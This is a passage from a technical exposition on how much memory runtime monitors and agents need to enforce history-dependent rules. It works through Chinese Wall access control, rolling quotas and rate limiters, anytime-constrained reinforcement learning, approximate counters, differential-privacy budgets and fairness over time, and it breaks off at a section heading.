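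A record of which files Maya has read is enough to enforce the Chinese Wall. Let H be the set of those files. When she asks for another file, the monitor checks whether H contains a file from the same company. If not, it checks whether H contains any file from the same group. Neither check depends on the order in which she read the files.

Remembering which files a program has read is also enough to enforce the *low-water-mark* rule, which protects reliable data from contamination. Every program and file has an integrity level. A program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy file it has read, and it may write only to files at or below its level. For example, a program that has read an anonymous upload can no longer change the payroll. The set of files a program has read determines its level, but if the levels form a single ranking, a monitor can enforce the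 rule by storing only the current level.

Fong's third example comes from Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary (1998), in *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code*, who wanted to let people run downloaded programs without trusting them. Their *one-out-of-k* rule lets a program act as one of several types, but not mix them. In Fong's version there are three:

| Type | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Browser | use the network, temporary files and the screen |
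| Editor | use the user's files, temporary files and the screen |
| Shell | use the screen and start other programs |

The monitor allows an action if the set of past actions, with the new one added, still fits within at least one row. Once a program has used the network, it counts as a browser and can no longer open the user's files. A program that obeys the rule can produce 14 different sets of actions, but the monitor only needs to track which types remain possible. That takes five states: all three types, browser or editor, and each type alone.

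Edjlali and colleagues looked for short summaries because keeping and searching a full log would probably have been too slow. Typical Java programs crossed between protection domains about 30,000 times per second of processor time. For a rule that forbids combining network access with reading local files, they replaced the log with two yes-or-no values.

### When the order matters

Suppose two clients, A and B, each send Maya one question, and she must wait for both and then answer in the order they asked. Let a and b be their questions, and c and d her answers to A and B. The rule permits only the complete sequences abcd and badc, and their beginnings, such as ab or bad. Fong uses these two sequences to prove that remembering the set of past events, without their order, is sometimes not enough.

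Suppose a shallow history automaton could enforce the rule. It would have to accept both sequences, so its memory would pass through these sets:

abcd: ∅ → {a} → {a, b} → {a, b, c} → {a, b, c, d}

badc: ∅ → {b} → {a, b} → {a, b, d} → {a, b, c, d}

After ab and after ba, the memory is the same set, {a, b}. The first sequence requires the automaton to allow c from that set, and the second requires it to allow d, so it must also allow d after ab. The memory is then {a, b, d}, and the second sequence requires the automaton to allow c from there. It therefore accepts abdc, and by the same reasoning it accepts bacd. The rule forbids both, so no shallow history automaton can enforce it.

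Once both questions have arrived, the rule depends on which came first, and the set of past actions doesn't record that. There are enough possible sets, since four actions form 16 and the rule needs only eight memory states: one for the start, one after each of a, b, ab, ba, abc and bad, and one for the end.

Order also matters in practical security rules. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes an attack in which a program reads a private login key, connects to another machine and then runs a command there. Each step is ordinary by itself. Galletta's rule stops a program from running commands if it has read a key and then connected. A program that connected first and read the key afterwards may still run commands, even though it has taken the same actions. The monitor tracks two yes-or-no conditions, "key read" and "connected after key read",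 and the second can become true only once the first is. It therefore has three possible states, fewer than the four possible sets of actions (neither, reading only, connecting only, or both).

Fong points out that the result depends on what counts as an action. If each action were numbered by its place in the sequence, the set of actions would contain the full history.

Erasing entries can also help. Suppose a document goes back and forth between drafting and checking, and may be sent only immediately after a check. After one round, a set that only grows contains both steps and doesn't show which came last. If each new step erases the previous one, the set always shows the latest. But erasing entries isn't enough for every rule. Two actions can form only four sets, but they can form eight sequences of length three. If a rule permits something different after each of those sequences, four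 sets can't distinguish them all, however entries are erased.

### The smallest memory for the Chinese Wall

Suppose a firm advises three groups of four competing companies and holds ten files on each company, or 120 files in total. Brewer and Nash record who has read what in a table with one yes-or-no cell for each person and file, so Maya's record takes 120 bits.

Because she obeys the rule, in each group she has read either nothing or one or more files from a single company. Ten files have 1,023 non-empty subsets, so with four companies there are 1 + 4 × 1,023 = 4,093 possibilities per group. Cubing that for the three groups gives about 69 billion possibilities, so recording exactly which files she has read takes about 36 bits.

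Most of that information doesn't affect what she may read next. She may read the same files whether she has already read one Oil Company A file or all ten. The monitor needs to store only which company's files, if any, she has read in each group. That gives five possibilities for each of the three groups, so there are 5³ = 125 memory states, which fit in seven bits.

No smaller memory allows full compliance. If two histories differ in some group, then in at least one of them Maya has read a company there, say Oil Company A. In the other she has read either nothing or a different company, say Oil Company B. Either way, she may read B's files after the second history but not after the first, so the two histories need different states. The 125 states are therefore the equivalence classes in the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

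The number of states the monitor needs depends on which companies conflict. In *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) cite Lin's 1989 argument that conflicts don't always divide companies into separate groups. A conglomerate may compete with both a bank and an oil company that don't compete with each other. To control reading of these three companies' data, the monitor needs only three states: nothing read, conglomerate read, and at least one of the others read. If all three companies competed with each other, it would need four.

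Brewer and Nash also limit writing, because secrets can reach a competitor through a third company's files. If Maya copied Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, a colleague who advises Bank A and Oil Company B could read them there. She may therefore write to a company's files only if she has read no other company's confidential files. This means Maya can edit Oil Company A's files until she opens one from Bank A, and from then on she can write to neither company's files, which the original paper left implicit and Capozucca and colleagues point out. The monitor needs no extra memory to enforce this, since the 125 states already show whether she has read more than one company's files.

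### Ordering rules by the information they need

Fong extends his method from sets to any kind of memory, provided the monitor can update its memory using only the old state and the new action.

Fong proves that if one memory distinguishes every pair of histories that another does, and some further pairs, it can enforce every rule the other can and at least one more. This orders rules by the information a monitor needs, from *memoryless* rules, which permit or forbid each action once and for all, to rules that may need the full history. Galletta notes that seccomp-bpf, a widely used Linux filter, has no memory of past actions. It can block every connection on the port used for remote logins, or none, but it can't block only those made after a key is read.

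Two kinds of memory can each enforce rules that the other can't. Java can check access by *stack inspection*, which looks at the parts of a program that are currently running. This can enforce "no printing while a payment is in progress". A set that only grows can't enforce that rule, because it is the same during a second payment as it was after the first. But it can enforce "no printing once a payment has ever been made", which stack inspection can't. A memory of only what is in progress can't enforce the Chinese Wall rule either, because Maya could close one company's file and then open its competitor's.

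A shallow history can still grow with the number of possible actions. *Execution Monitoring Enforcement under Memory-Limitation Constraints* (Chamseddine Talhi, Nadia Tawbi and Mourad Debbabi, 2008) added a limit on size. Its *bounded history automata* store a history only up to a fixed size, so rules can be classified by how much history they need. Maya's monitor can work with three entries, one for the first file she reads in each group, however many files the firm holds.

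That works only if the monitor can select what to store. A window of the last k reads fails here for any k, as it did for the refund clerk. If Maya reads one file from Oil Company A and then opens the same Bank A file k times, her window matches that of her colleague Leo, who has opened only the Bank A file. But only Leo may read Oil Company B's files. Even a log of the last 1,000 reads isn't enough to enforce the rule, although it takes about 6,900 bits and the task needs only seven.

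Ignoring repeats helps only while the number of files is fixed. With ten files per company, Maya can read at most 20 different files from the other two groups after her latest Oil Company A file. A list of the last 21 different files would therefore always include one from each company she has read. This list takes about 145 bits and would have to grow whenever the firm added files.

### Whose reads count

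Brewer and Nash insist that the record of reads must follow the person, because if each program had its own record, Maya could read Oil Company A's files in one program and Oil Company B's in another. Edjlali and colleagues similarly conclude that histories must persist from one program to the next, since an attack can use several programs in turn, each of which obeys the rule by itself. The monitor in Galletta's example keeps a separate record for each running process, and its guarantees depend on the assumption that an attacker doesn't split the attack between processes.

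Rules for AI agents that use software tools can also depend on earlier calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) separates such rules from those that a monitor can check from the current call alone. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) keep the record of earlier calls in a monitor that the agent is not allowed to alter.

The write rule could arguably use a narrower record, kept for each program instead of each person. In *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, Sandhu (1992) objected that Brewer and Nash's model is too restrictive in practice because it treats a person and the programs running on their behalf as the same. Under the model's write rule, a consultant with two clients can't update either client's files. If the rule applied to each program separately, Maya could edit Oil Company A's files in a program that had no access to Bank A's. That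 would stop a program from secretly copying data between the two clients, but the firm would have to trust Maya not to retype what she remembered.

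## Quotas and spending caps: keeping count against a cumulative limit

To enforce a quota, a monitor has to keep count, whereas the Chinese Wall monitor only has to record whose files Maya has read. Quotas limit the total because one more hour of pumping from a stream, or one more request to a website, does little harm by itself. How much an agent has to remember depends on the period the total covers and on whether the limit must hold every time or only on average.

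### Midnight resets and rolling windows

Suppose a farm's licence lets it pump water from a stream for up to three hours a day. At the start of each hour, a controller decides whether to run the pump for that hour. If the day runs from midnight to midnight and the controller can read a clock, it only needs to remember how many hours the pump has run since midnight. The count is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the controller needs four memory states, or two bits.

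Under this rule, however, the pump can run from 21:00 until midnight and on until 03:00. That is six hours without a break, twice the daily quota, and the stream may run dry. Websites have the same problem when they limit how many requests each visitor may send. In *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, Desgats describes the limiter at the network company Cloudflare and notes that a counter that resets at regular intervals lets regular traffic spikes through.

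Now suppose the licence allows three hours in any 24 consecutive hours. A simple count no longer works, because every hour an old hour drops out of the window, and the count doesn't show whether the pump was running then. Datar, Gionis and colleagues (2002) point out this problem in *Maintaining Stream Statistics over Sliding Windows*.

The controller can instead remember the earliest times it may start each of the next three pump runs, which is all it needs to know about the past. The pump may run at most three times in any 24 hours, so each run sets the earliest time for the third run after it. If the last three runs started at 09:00, 13:00 and 20:00, the next three can't start before 09:00, 13:00 and 20:00 the following day, respectively.

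Measured from the next decision, each of these three waits is a whole number of hours from 0 to 23. No two are the same, because the pump starts at most once an hour. (If it has not run for a day, the waits are 0, 1 and 2.) The number of possible memory states is therefore the number of ways to choose three different numbers out of 24:

24 choose 3 = (24 × 23 × 22) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 2,024

If the pump stays off, each of the three waits falls by one, but the first never falls below 0, the second below 1 or the third below 2. If the pump runs, the controller deletes the first wait, reduces the other two by one and adds a new wait of 23.

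No smaller memory allows full compliance, because every set of three waits can occur and any two sets allow different schedules of future runs. For example, if the waits are 5, 9 and 20 hours, the pump may run in 5 hours and again in 9. If they are 5, 11 and 20 hours, it may not run the second time at 9 hours. The 2,024 sets are therefore the equivalence classes, and telling them apart takes 11 bits. A clock doesn't help, because all of them can occur at the same time of day.

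A complete log would hardly be larger. The previous 23 hours can contain at most three runs, which allows 2,048 patterns, and the controller can safely merge only a few of them. For example, it can treat a single run 22 hours before the next decision as no run at all, because that run drops out of the window before the pump could run three more times.

For a limit of k hours in any W hours, the same argument gives W choose k states, compared with k + 1 for a limit that resets at midnight. Tracking a limit of 12 hours in any 24 takes 2,704,156 states, or 22 bits, while tracking a 12-hour limit that resets at midnight takes 13 states, or four bits.

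An agent that has to report the exact count, with no cap on it, needs even more memory. Ben Basat, Einziger and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Summing over Sliding Windows*, show that it needs one bit for every step in the window. Suppose two different records of the last W steps left the agent in the same memory state, and no further uses occur. Once everything before the latest step at which the records differ has expired, the true counts differ by one, but the agent would report the same number for both.

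### Cheaper ways to stay within a rolling limit

A controller that doesn't need full freedom can use less memory. Tony Finch, on the blog dotat.at (2026), recommends a *linear* limiter, which stores a single time for each client. For the pump, each run moves the stored time forward by eight hours, and the pump may run only if the new time is still in the past. The stored time never lags more than 24 hours behind the present. After a long idle period, the pump can therefore run three times in quick succession, and then about once every eight hours. For example, it could run five times in 24 hours, at 00:00, 01:00, 02:00, 09:00 and 17:00.

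The following table compares five controllers, all of which can see a clock:

| Controller | Memory | Most pumping in any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only at 06:00, 14:00 and 22:00 | none | 3 hours |
| Leaves at least eight hours between starts | 8 states, 3 bits | 3 hours |
| Resets its count at midnight | 4 states, 2 bits | 6 hours |
| Linear limiter | 23 states, 5 bits | 5 hours |
| Exact rolling limit | 2,024 states, 11 bits | 3 hours |

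The first two controllers never break the rolling limit, but they can't run the pump for three hours in a row when a field needs it. Finch considers exact logs wasteful and argues that they let a client repeat an opening burst in every window, whereas a linear limiter spreads requests out. For a busy server, smooth traffic may matter more than an exact total.

Caution saves less memory when the farmer can restrict the controller's choices. By the theorem of Colcombet and colleagues, a cautious controller may then need as many memory states as there are classes in the largest set in which none is stricter than another. Among sets of waits that add up to 34 hours, none is stricter than another, since one wait can be longer only if another is shorter. There are 66 such sets, and no larger collection of classes meets the condition, so cautious compliance can take up to seven bits. For the midnight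 quota, the four possible counts can be ranked from lenient to strict, so a cautious controller needs no memory.

Real rules often combine both kinds of window. The UK CAA's *ORO.FTL.210 Flight times and duty periods* limits aircrew to 100 hours of flying in any 28 consecutive days, 900 in a calendar year and 1,000 in any 12 consecutive calendar months. Without the last limit, a pilot could fly about 1,300 hours in 12 months by flying heavily at the end of one year and the start of the next. If the 12 months are whole calendar months, the airline can enforce that limit with monthly totals, but it needs daily totals for the 28-day limit.

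Someone other than the agent can also keep the record. Many visitors to Europe's Schengen area may stay for up to 90 days in any 180-day period, a limit that takes 176 bits to track exactly by the same formula. Border guards used to rely on passport stamps. The European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026) announced that an automated register had fully replaced the stamps at the external borders of the EU, except in Cyprus and Ireland. The IETF's *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (2026), a draft internet standard, would have servers send clients their remaining quota, so that clients needn't keep their own count.

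### Limits that hold only on average

Suppose another licence covers a dry season of 100 days and allows pumping on ten of them. If the limit only has to hold on average over many seasons, the controller doesn't need to remember how many days it has pumped or track the date. It can run the pump each day with probability 0.1, which gives an average of ten pumping days per season.

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard work on problems in which an agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget. If any policy can meet the budget, one of the best policies uses only the present situation, choosing at random where necessary. This is because expected rewards and costs depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each situation at each step. If a controller with perfect memory runs the pump on 30% of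 the occasions when day 40 is dry, one without memory can run it with probability 0.3 on a dry day 40. If it matches every other frequency too, its expected reward and cost will be the same.

With a probability of 0.1 per day, the pump still exceeds its ten-day quota in about 42% of seasons. To cut that to 1%, the controller has to lower the probability to about 0.049. The pump then runs on 4.9 days on average, leaving about half the quota unused. Any probability above zero leaves some risk, because the pump could still run on eleven days by chance.

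A controller with a calendar could use the whole quota without counting by choosing ten dates in advance. It would never exceed the cap, but it couldn't save the water for the days when it is needed most. Suppose the value of pumping varies independently from day to day, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Pumping on ten fixed dates gives a total value of 5 on average. A controller that pumps only on the most valuable 4.9% of days, without counting, averages about 4.8 and still breaks the cap in 1% of seasons. A controller that counts can pump on every day worth more than 0.9 until it has used its ten days. It averages about 8.4 and never breaks the cap. The count takes eleven states, which fit in four bits.

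### Limits that hold every time

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study budgets that an agent must never exceed. They compare the problem to driving, since a car cannot run on fuel that the driver only expects to have. They prove that an agent can do arbitrarily badly if it ignores what it has already spent, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps.

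Suppose a trader has a budget of €100 and must first pay a fee, which is either nothing or €100 with equal probability. The trader can then spend €100 on a deal worth €10,000. A trader who remembers the fee can take the deal whenever the fee was nothing, gaining €5,000 on average before costs. Without that memory, the trader must either refuse the deal every time or risk going over budget.

McMahan and Zhu prove that the agent needs to track only the total spent so far, the current state and the step, not each individual expense. The agent considers only actions that are certain to keep the total within the budget, and chooses among them as in an ordinary planning problem. A strict limit takes more memory than an average one, but they also prove that it never requires the agent to choose actions at random.

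There are few possible running totals if costs are whole numbers and the budget is modest. If costs are very precise, the number of possible totals can double with every step, and finding the best policy is NP-hard. The problem includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that respects them all is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu round the costs, which makes planning fast but may let the agent overspend slightly. Planning for a slightly smaller budget can prevent this, but the resulting policy may be less valuable.

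The same idea works for agents that learn by trial and error. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to what the agent observes. In its simplest form, the update is:

z(0) = budget

z(t + 1) = z(t) − cost(t)

Once the remaining budget z falls below zero, the agent receives a large penalty at every step instead of its normal reward. With an infinite penalty, any solution with a finite total cost provably stays within the budget with probability 1. In practice the penalty is finite, so the guarantee is only approximate.

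Experiments with simulated pendulums and robots compared this method with others that limit the average cost. When balancing a double pendulum, the average-cost methods kept to the budget on average but exceeded it in some runs. They had learned to favour performance from some starting positions and safety from others. Agents that could see their remaining budget stayed within it in the pendulum tasks, but a few runs exceeded it in a more complex robot task.

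When the researchers removed z from the double-pendulum agent's observations but kept the penalty, the agent used much less of its budget and performed worse. It had to act cautiously because it couldn't tell how much of the budget was left. In a simpler task with a single pendulum, removing z made little difference. Every run started from nearly the same position, so agents had spent similar amounts by any given moment and didn't need a separate record. A test that always starts from the same position can therefore fail to reveal an agent's need for memory.

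An agent that sees its remaining budget can also adapt to a new budget, since the budget is the starting value of z. But Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent breaches while the agent is learning. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes a method that reduces these breaches by adjusting the starting budget during training.

An agent that only has to keep its total cost low may not need to remember what it has spent. Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2022), in *Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems*, minimise the highest total cost that could occur and, when costs add up over time, include the running total in the state. Their paper *On Robust Control of Partially Observed Uncertain Systems with Additive Costs* (2022) shows that an agent that can see the system's whole state can leave out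 the running total. Past costs add the same amount to every option, so they don't change which one is best. Under a cap, however, past costs determine which options keep the total within the limit.

Past losses can also matter without a cap if part of the state is hidden. Suppose a pump may have a leak that has already wasted a lot of water. The worst possible total depends on past and future losses together, so the controller has to track how much water could have been lost in each case, with a leak and without one.

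### Approximate counting

An exact count up to a million takes 20 bits. One such counter takes little memory, but a program may need millions. In 1978 Robert Morris needed 17,576 counters for a spellchecker, one for each three-letter combination, and found a way to make each one smaller. *Optimal Bounds for Approximate Counting* (Nelson and Yu, 2020) explains his method and works out how little memory it can use.

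Morris's counter stores a number X, which starts at zero. At each use, it increases X by one with probability 1/2 to the power X. The first use always raises X to 1, the next raises it to 2 with probability one half, and later increases become rarer still. The estimate of the true count is 2 to the power X, minus 1. It is correct on average but varies widely. A more precise version uses 1 + a in place of 2, where a is a small positive number:

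probability of increasing X = 1 / (1 + a)^X

estimate of N = ((1 + a)^X − 1) / a

variance of the estimate = a N (N − 1) / 2

With a = 0.02, the typical error is about 10% of the count. X reaches only about 500 when the true count is a million, so it fits in nine bits.

Nelson and Yu prove that the memory needed to estimate a count grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the count, so a much larger count takes only slightly more memory. Cutting the chance of a bad estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only about one more bit, whereas earlier analyses suggested about ten. Halving the permitted error takes about two more bits.

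An agent that enforces a cap of a million with such a counter, with a = 0.02, must stop when the estimate reaches about 800,000 to keep the risk of exceeding the cap to 1%. The counter saves 11 bits of memory, but the agent gives up about a fifth of its quota.

This trade is impossible if the agent must never exceed the cap and has no clock or other external count. If it could use the resource and later return to the same memory state, then with enough bad luck it could repeat this until it passed the cap. Every use must therefore put it in a state it has never been in before, so nine bits, or 512 states, allow at most 511 uses. Accepting a 1% risk of exceeding the cap raises that limit to about 800,000. A stack of tokens would avoid the problem by keeping the count outside the agent.

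Rolling limits can also use approximate counts. Datar and colleagues record the most recent uses one by one and put older ones into groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, storing only each group's size and the time of its latest use. Only the oldest group can be partly outside the window, so the method counts half of it. For a fixed percentage error, the memory grows with the square of the logarithm of the window's length. Datar and colleagues prove that no method, even a randomised one, can do fundamentally better.

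Ben Basat and colleagues allow a fixed error instead. For a long window, accepting an error of up to five uses in either direction cuts the memory needed by nearly 90%. An agent with this counter has to stop when the estimate is five below the cap to be sure of not exceeding it, and the true count may then be as much as ten below the cap.

Cloudflare's limiter stores only two numbers, the request counts for the current minute and the previous one, and assumes the previous minute's requests were evenly spread. Suppose a visitor sent 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The last 60 seconds include three quarters of the previous minute, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under a limit of 50. In a check of 400 million requests, Desgats found the limiter had wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of them.

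That figure applies to ordinary traffic. Someone who knew the formula could send 50 requests in the last second of one minute and 25 more by the middle of the next. The estimate would never exceed 50, even though 75 requests would have arrived in about half a minute.

### Privacy budgets

Privacy can also run out by degrees. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced *differential privacy* in 2006 as a way to measure how much a release of data can reveal about one person. A release has a privacy loss of at most ε if changing that person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. When someone makes two releases, the factors multiply, so the losses add up:

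e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

Suppose a phone answers a yes-or-no question about its owner truthfully with probability 73% and falsely otherwise. A single answer has a privacy loss of 1 and reveals little. But if the phone answers the same question 15 times, with fresh randomness each time, the majority answer is correct 97% of the time.

An organisation can cap total privacy loss with a *privacy filter*, which blocks any release that would take the total over a fixed budget. A *privacy odometer* gives an upper bound on the loss so far without capping it. Ryan Rogers, Aaron Roth, Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan introduced both in 2016. Earlier theorems mostly assumed that an analyst decides in advance how many releases to make and how much privacy loss to allow for each, but in practice people often decide after seeing earlier results.

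If the organisation simply adds up the losses, one running total serves as both filter and odometer. A sharper bound uses S, the sum of the squared losses. Except for a small probability δ, the total loss is at most:

√(2 S ln(1/δ)) + S/2

For 100 releases with a loss of 0.1 each, simple addition gives 10, while this bound gives about 5.8 with δ at one in a million. The memory is still a single number. Justin Whitehouse and colleagues showed in 2023 that a filter can use this bound even if the analyst chooses each release based on earlier ones. An odometer needs a somewhat looser bound, because the bound must hold even if the analyst uses earlier results to decide when to read the odometer. Vitaly Feldman and Tijana Zrnic proposed in 2021 that filters track each person's loss separately, which requires a running total for everyone in the data.

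A filter protects people only if its budget is a real limit. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) examined the code that Apple used to collect data such as emoji and newly typed words from people who had agreed to share it. Each computer added random noise to a record before sending it, with a privacy loss of 1 or 2 per record. It kept a balance for each type of data, deducted one for every record it sent, and topped the balance up every day.

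For the four uses Apple first announced, the settings allowed a total loss of 16 per day, a factor of almost nine million. One of the four didn't yet seem to work on Macs, so the actual maximum there was 6. Unused allowance carried over, so someone who used no emoji for 20 days could then use 20 in one day, in ten languages, and the computer would send all of them within two days.

The computer counted correctly, but it had no lifetime limit. At 16 records per day, it was allowed to send 5,840 in a year. A daily limit can work for a stream that refills overnight, but the computer can't take back records it has sent.

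These totals are upper bounds on the actual loss. Apple sent the records without user or device identifiers, which makes it harder to combine several from one person. Tang and colleagues did not determine how much this helps. They also found that anyone with administrator access to the computer could raise the balance by editing a database.

Apple has since published an overview of the system that lists its settings, including a privacy loss of 4 for emoji with one submission per day, so the allowance still renews daily. The US Census Bureau instead set a single budget of 19.61 for the 2020 census population tables that states use to redraw electoral districts. That budget didn't renew, but later tables from the same census added to the total loss.

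## Sharing doughnuts and vaccines fairly over time

A quota limits how much one user may take. When several people share a supply, what each should get next also depends on what the others have already had. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) call this *non-Markovian fairness*. They illustrate it with two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries. One sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then to country B for two months. The other sends each country 10,000 doses a month for four months.

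| End of month | A's lead, A first | A's lead, equal shipments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both countries end up with 40,000 doses either way. But under the first schedule B goes two months without any vaccine, which can lead to deaths in an epidemic. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie raised a similar problem in a 1989 paper, *Equality and Time*. He imagined a very unequal society whose members later swap places, so their whole lives are equal although they are never equal at any one time.

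### When to judge fairness

Alamdari and colleagues begin with a *status function*, which takes the history so far and gives one number for each person or country affected. Here the number is the doses received. A second function turns these numbers into a fairness score, such as minus the gap between the two countries. The result depends on when someone works out the score:

| Kind of fairness | When to score | Total for "A first" |
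|---|---|---|
| Long-term | only at the end | 0 |
| Periodic | at regular intervals, here every two months | −40,000 |
| Anytime | after every step, here every month | −80,000 |
| Bounded | when the history meets some condition, here once both countries have had some vaccine | −20,000 |

Equal shipments score 0 on all four. COVAX, the international programme that shared out COVID-19 vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation method accounted for past deliveries.

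Adding up scores can hide who lost out. Suppose each shipment of 20,000 doses goes to a single country. In the order A, B, A, B, country A leads after the first and third shipments and B never leads. In the order A, B, B, A, each country leads once. Both orders score −40,000 in total, because the score doesn't depend on which country is ahead.

Alamdari and colleagues capture the difference by subtracting the average status from each country's status at each step and adding up the results for each country. In the first order, A's sum is 10,000 + 0 + 10,000 + 0 = 20,000 and B's is −20,000. In the second, both sums are zero. The fairer order takes more memory, because a supplier needs four memory states to keep its place in the cycle A, B, B, A, but only two for A, B.

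### Why taking turns needs memory

In *Normative Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) prove that a rule without memory cannot always guarantee that everyone gets a turn. In their example, a producer makes one item per round and two consumers keep asking for it. Whenever both are waiting, the situation looks the same, so a memoryless rule must always forbid serving the first consumer, always forbid serving the second, or never forbid either. Either ban leaves one consumer with nothing, and without a ban the producer may serve the same consumer every time. A rule whose memory state changes after each round can guarantee that both get served.

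The producer could instead toss a coin for each item, which would give each consumer half the items on average. But after 100 items, one consumer would have received, on average, about eight more than the other.

A fixed rotation needs one memory state per consumer. A queue, which serves consumers in the order they asked, needs many more. Five consumers can form 326 different queues, counting the empty one. If everyone is always asking, both rules serve consumers in the same order, so a newcomer can't tell which rule is in force. Huang and colleagues show that a newcomer who can withdraw a request and make it again can tell the rules apart, because this changes the order of a queue but not of a rotation.

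Now suppose a parent hands out doughnuts one at a time to Ella and Sam, and neither child may ever be more than one doughnut ahead. The parent needs three memory states:

| Memory state | Who may get the next doughnut |
|---|---|
| Ella is one ahead | only Sam |
| Level | either child |
| Sam is one ahead | only Ella |

The totals can grow without limit, but the parent only needs to remember whether the children are level and, if not, who is ahead. After 1,001 doughnuts, for example, it is enough to know which child has had 501 and which has had 500. Full compliance requires all three states, because each permits a different set of choices. Cautious compliance requires only two. A parent who remembers who got the last doughnut and always gives the next one to the other child never breaks the rule, but gives up the free choice it allows when the children are level.

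With five children, the parent has to remember which of them have had one more doughnut than the rest. That could be any group except all five, so there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 memory states.

### Which fairness records fit in a finite memory

Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can make the status function Markovian exactly when the function is *value-regular*. Markovian here means that the present situation and the memory state together determine everyone's status. A function is value-regular if it takes only finitely many values and, for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to it. Such a set of histories is called *regular*.

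To show that these conditions are enough, they run the automata for all the values side by side and record the current state of each one in the memory. After any history, exactly one automaton accepts, and its value is the status. For the converse, they start with a finite memory that works and build an automaton for each value, whose states are the pairs of situation and memory state. The automaton accepts in exactly those pairs that give its value.

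The children's totals fail the first condition because they have no upper limit. A status that records only which child is ahead, if either, has three values but fails the second condition. To determine when the other child takes the lead, the memory has to track the size of the lead, which has no upper limit, like the refund clerk's gap between purchases and refunds.

The theorem covers every possible history, including those that break the rule, so the parent's record needs a fourth value, "broken". With this value the parent can report a breach but not repair it, because the record doesn't include the size of the debt. For example, if Ella raids the box while the children are level and eats seven doughnuts, the parent needs to remember that Sam is owed seven. Unless the box has a known maximum size, a parent who wants to restore equality after any raid needs unlimited memory.

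The fairest policy can be non-Markovian even when the status function is Markovian. If the score adds up each country's advantage over time, the supplier has to track that sum as well as the current gap. A supplier that has to be fair every tenth step also needs to count steps, unless it can see a clock.

In practice, sharing often ends before the totals become unmanageable, so an agent can store them. But even a short run has many possible totals. If a shop bakes 100 doughnuts for five customers and some may go to waste, there are 96,560,646 possible combinations of totals, so the agent needs 27 bits to record the current one.

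### Learning to share doughnuts

Alamdari and colleagues simulated such a shop. It bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps, and each of its five customers has an 80% chance of being at the counter at each step. The server chooses one customer. If that customer is absent, the doughnut is wasted and the server gets no reward. Otherwise the reward is the sum, over all customers, of log(doughnuts so far + 1). A customer's first doughnut adds more to this sum than their tenth, so the server does best by favouring those who have had the fewest.

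They trained servers with five kinds of memory:

| Design | What the server remembers |
|---|---|
| Full | every customer's total |
| Min | each total minus the smallest total |
| Reset | each total since the customers were last level |
| RNN | whatever a recurrent neural network learns to keep |
| FairQCM | the same totals as Full, with extra imagined experience during training |

FairQCM (Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories) adapts the method that lets a coffee robot learn about every state of its reward machine at once. Suppose the customers have had 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2 doughnuts, and the server gives the next one to the third customer. The server learns from this step, but it can also work out what would have happened if the earlier totals had been 3, 4, 2, 3 and 3. The third customer would then have had three doughnuts, and the reward formula gives the reward for the new totals.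 The program creates these alternatives by adding one or two to each real total, which gives up to 32 extra training examples per step.

FairQCM shared more fairly than the other learned designs. The RNN did better than some of the hand-designed memories and quickly learned not to waste doughnuts, perhaps because avoiding waste depends on the recent past.

Min and Reset store enough to take turns, which depends only on who is behind, but not enough to predict the reward, which an information state must allow. Both store five zeros whether every customer has had no doughnuts or ten, while the reward is 0 in the first case and about 12 in the second. The missing information may have made learning harder.

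FairQCM also trained on 2,048 experiences at a time, compared with 64 for Full, Min and Reset. The experiment therefore shows that it needs fewer real doughnuts to learn, but not that it needs less computation.

The imagined lessons are accurate only if the server's records don't affect how customers behave. If customers stop coming after being passed over a few times, the situation the server sees must include their absence. The program must also choose which memories to imagine before it sees the result of an action. If it imagined extra cases only after winning a lottery, for example, it would overestimate the chance of winning. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the basic version of FairQCM eventually finds the best policy under standard conditions on learning.

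Their second experiment simulated a bank that lends to four people in two groups. At the start, members of one group repay with probability 50% and members of the other with probability 90%. Repaying a loan raises a person's credit score and defaulting lowers it. Over 40 steps, the bank must make a profit of at least 10% while keeping the numbers of loans to the two groups as equal as possible.

All the designs reached the profit target, and FairQCM again achieved the best fairness score. This time, like Min, it stored only how many more loans one group had received than the other. That difference determines the fairness score, but it doesn't show how the loans are spread within each group. If one member of each group received all of that group's loans, the bank could still get a perfect score even though the other two people got nothing.

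### Letting the past fade

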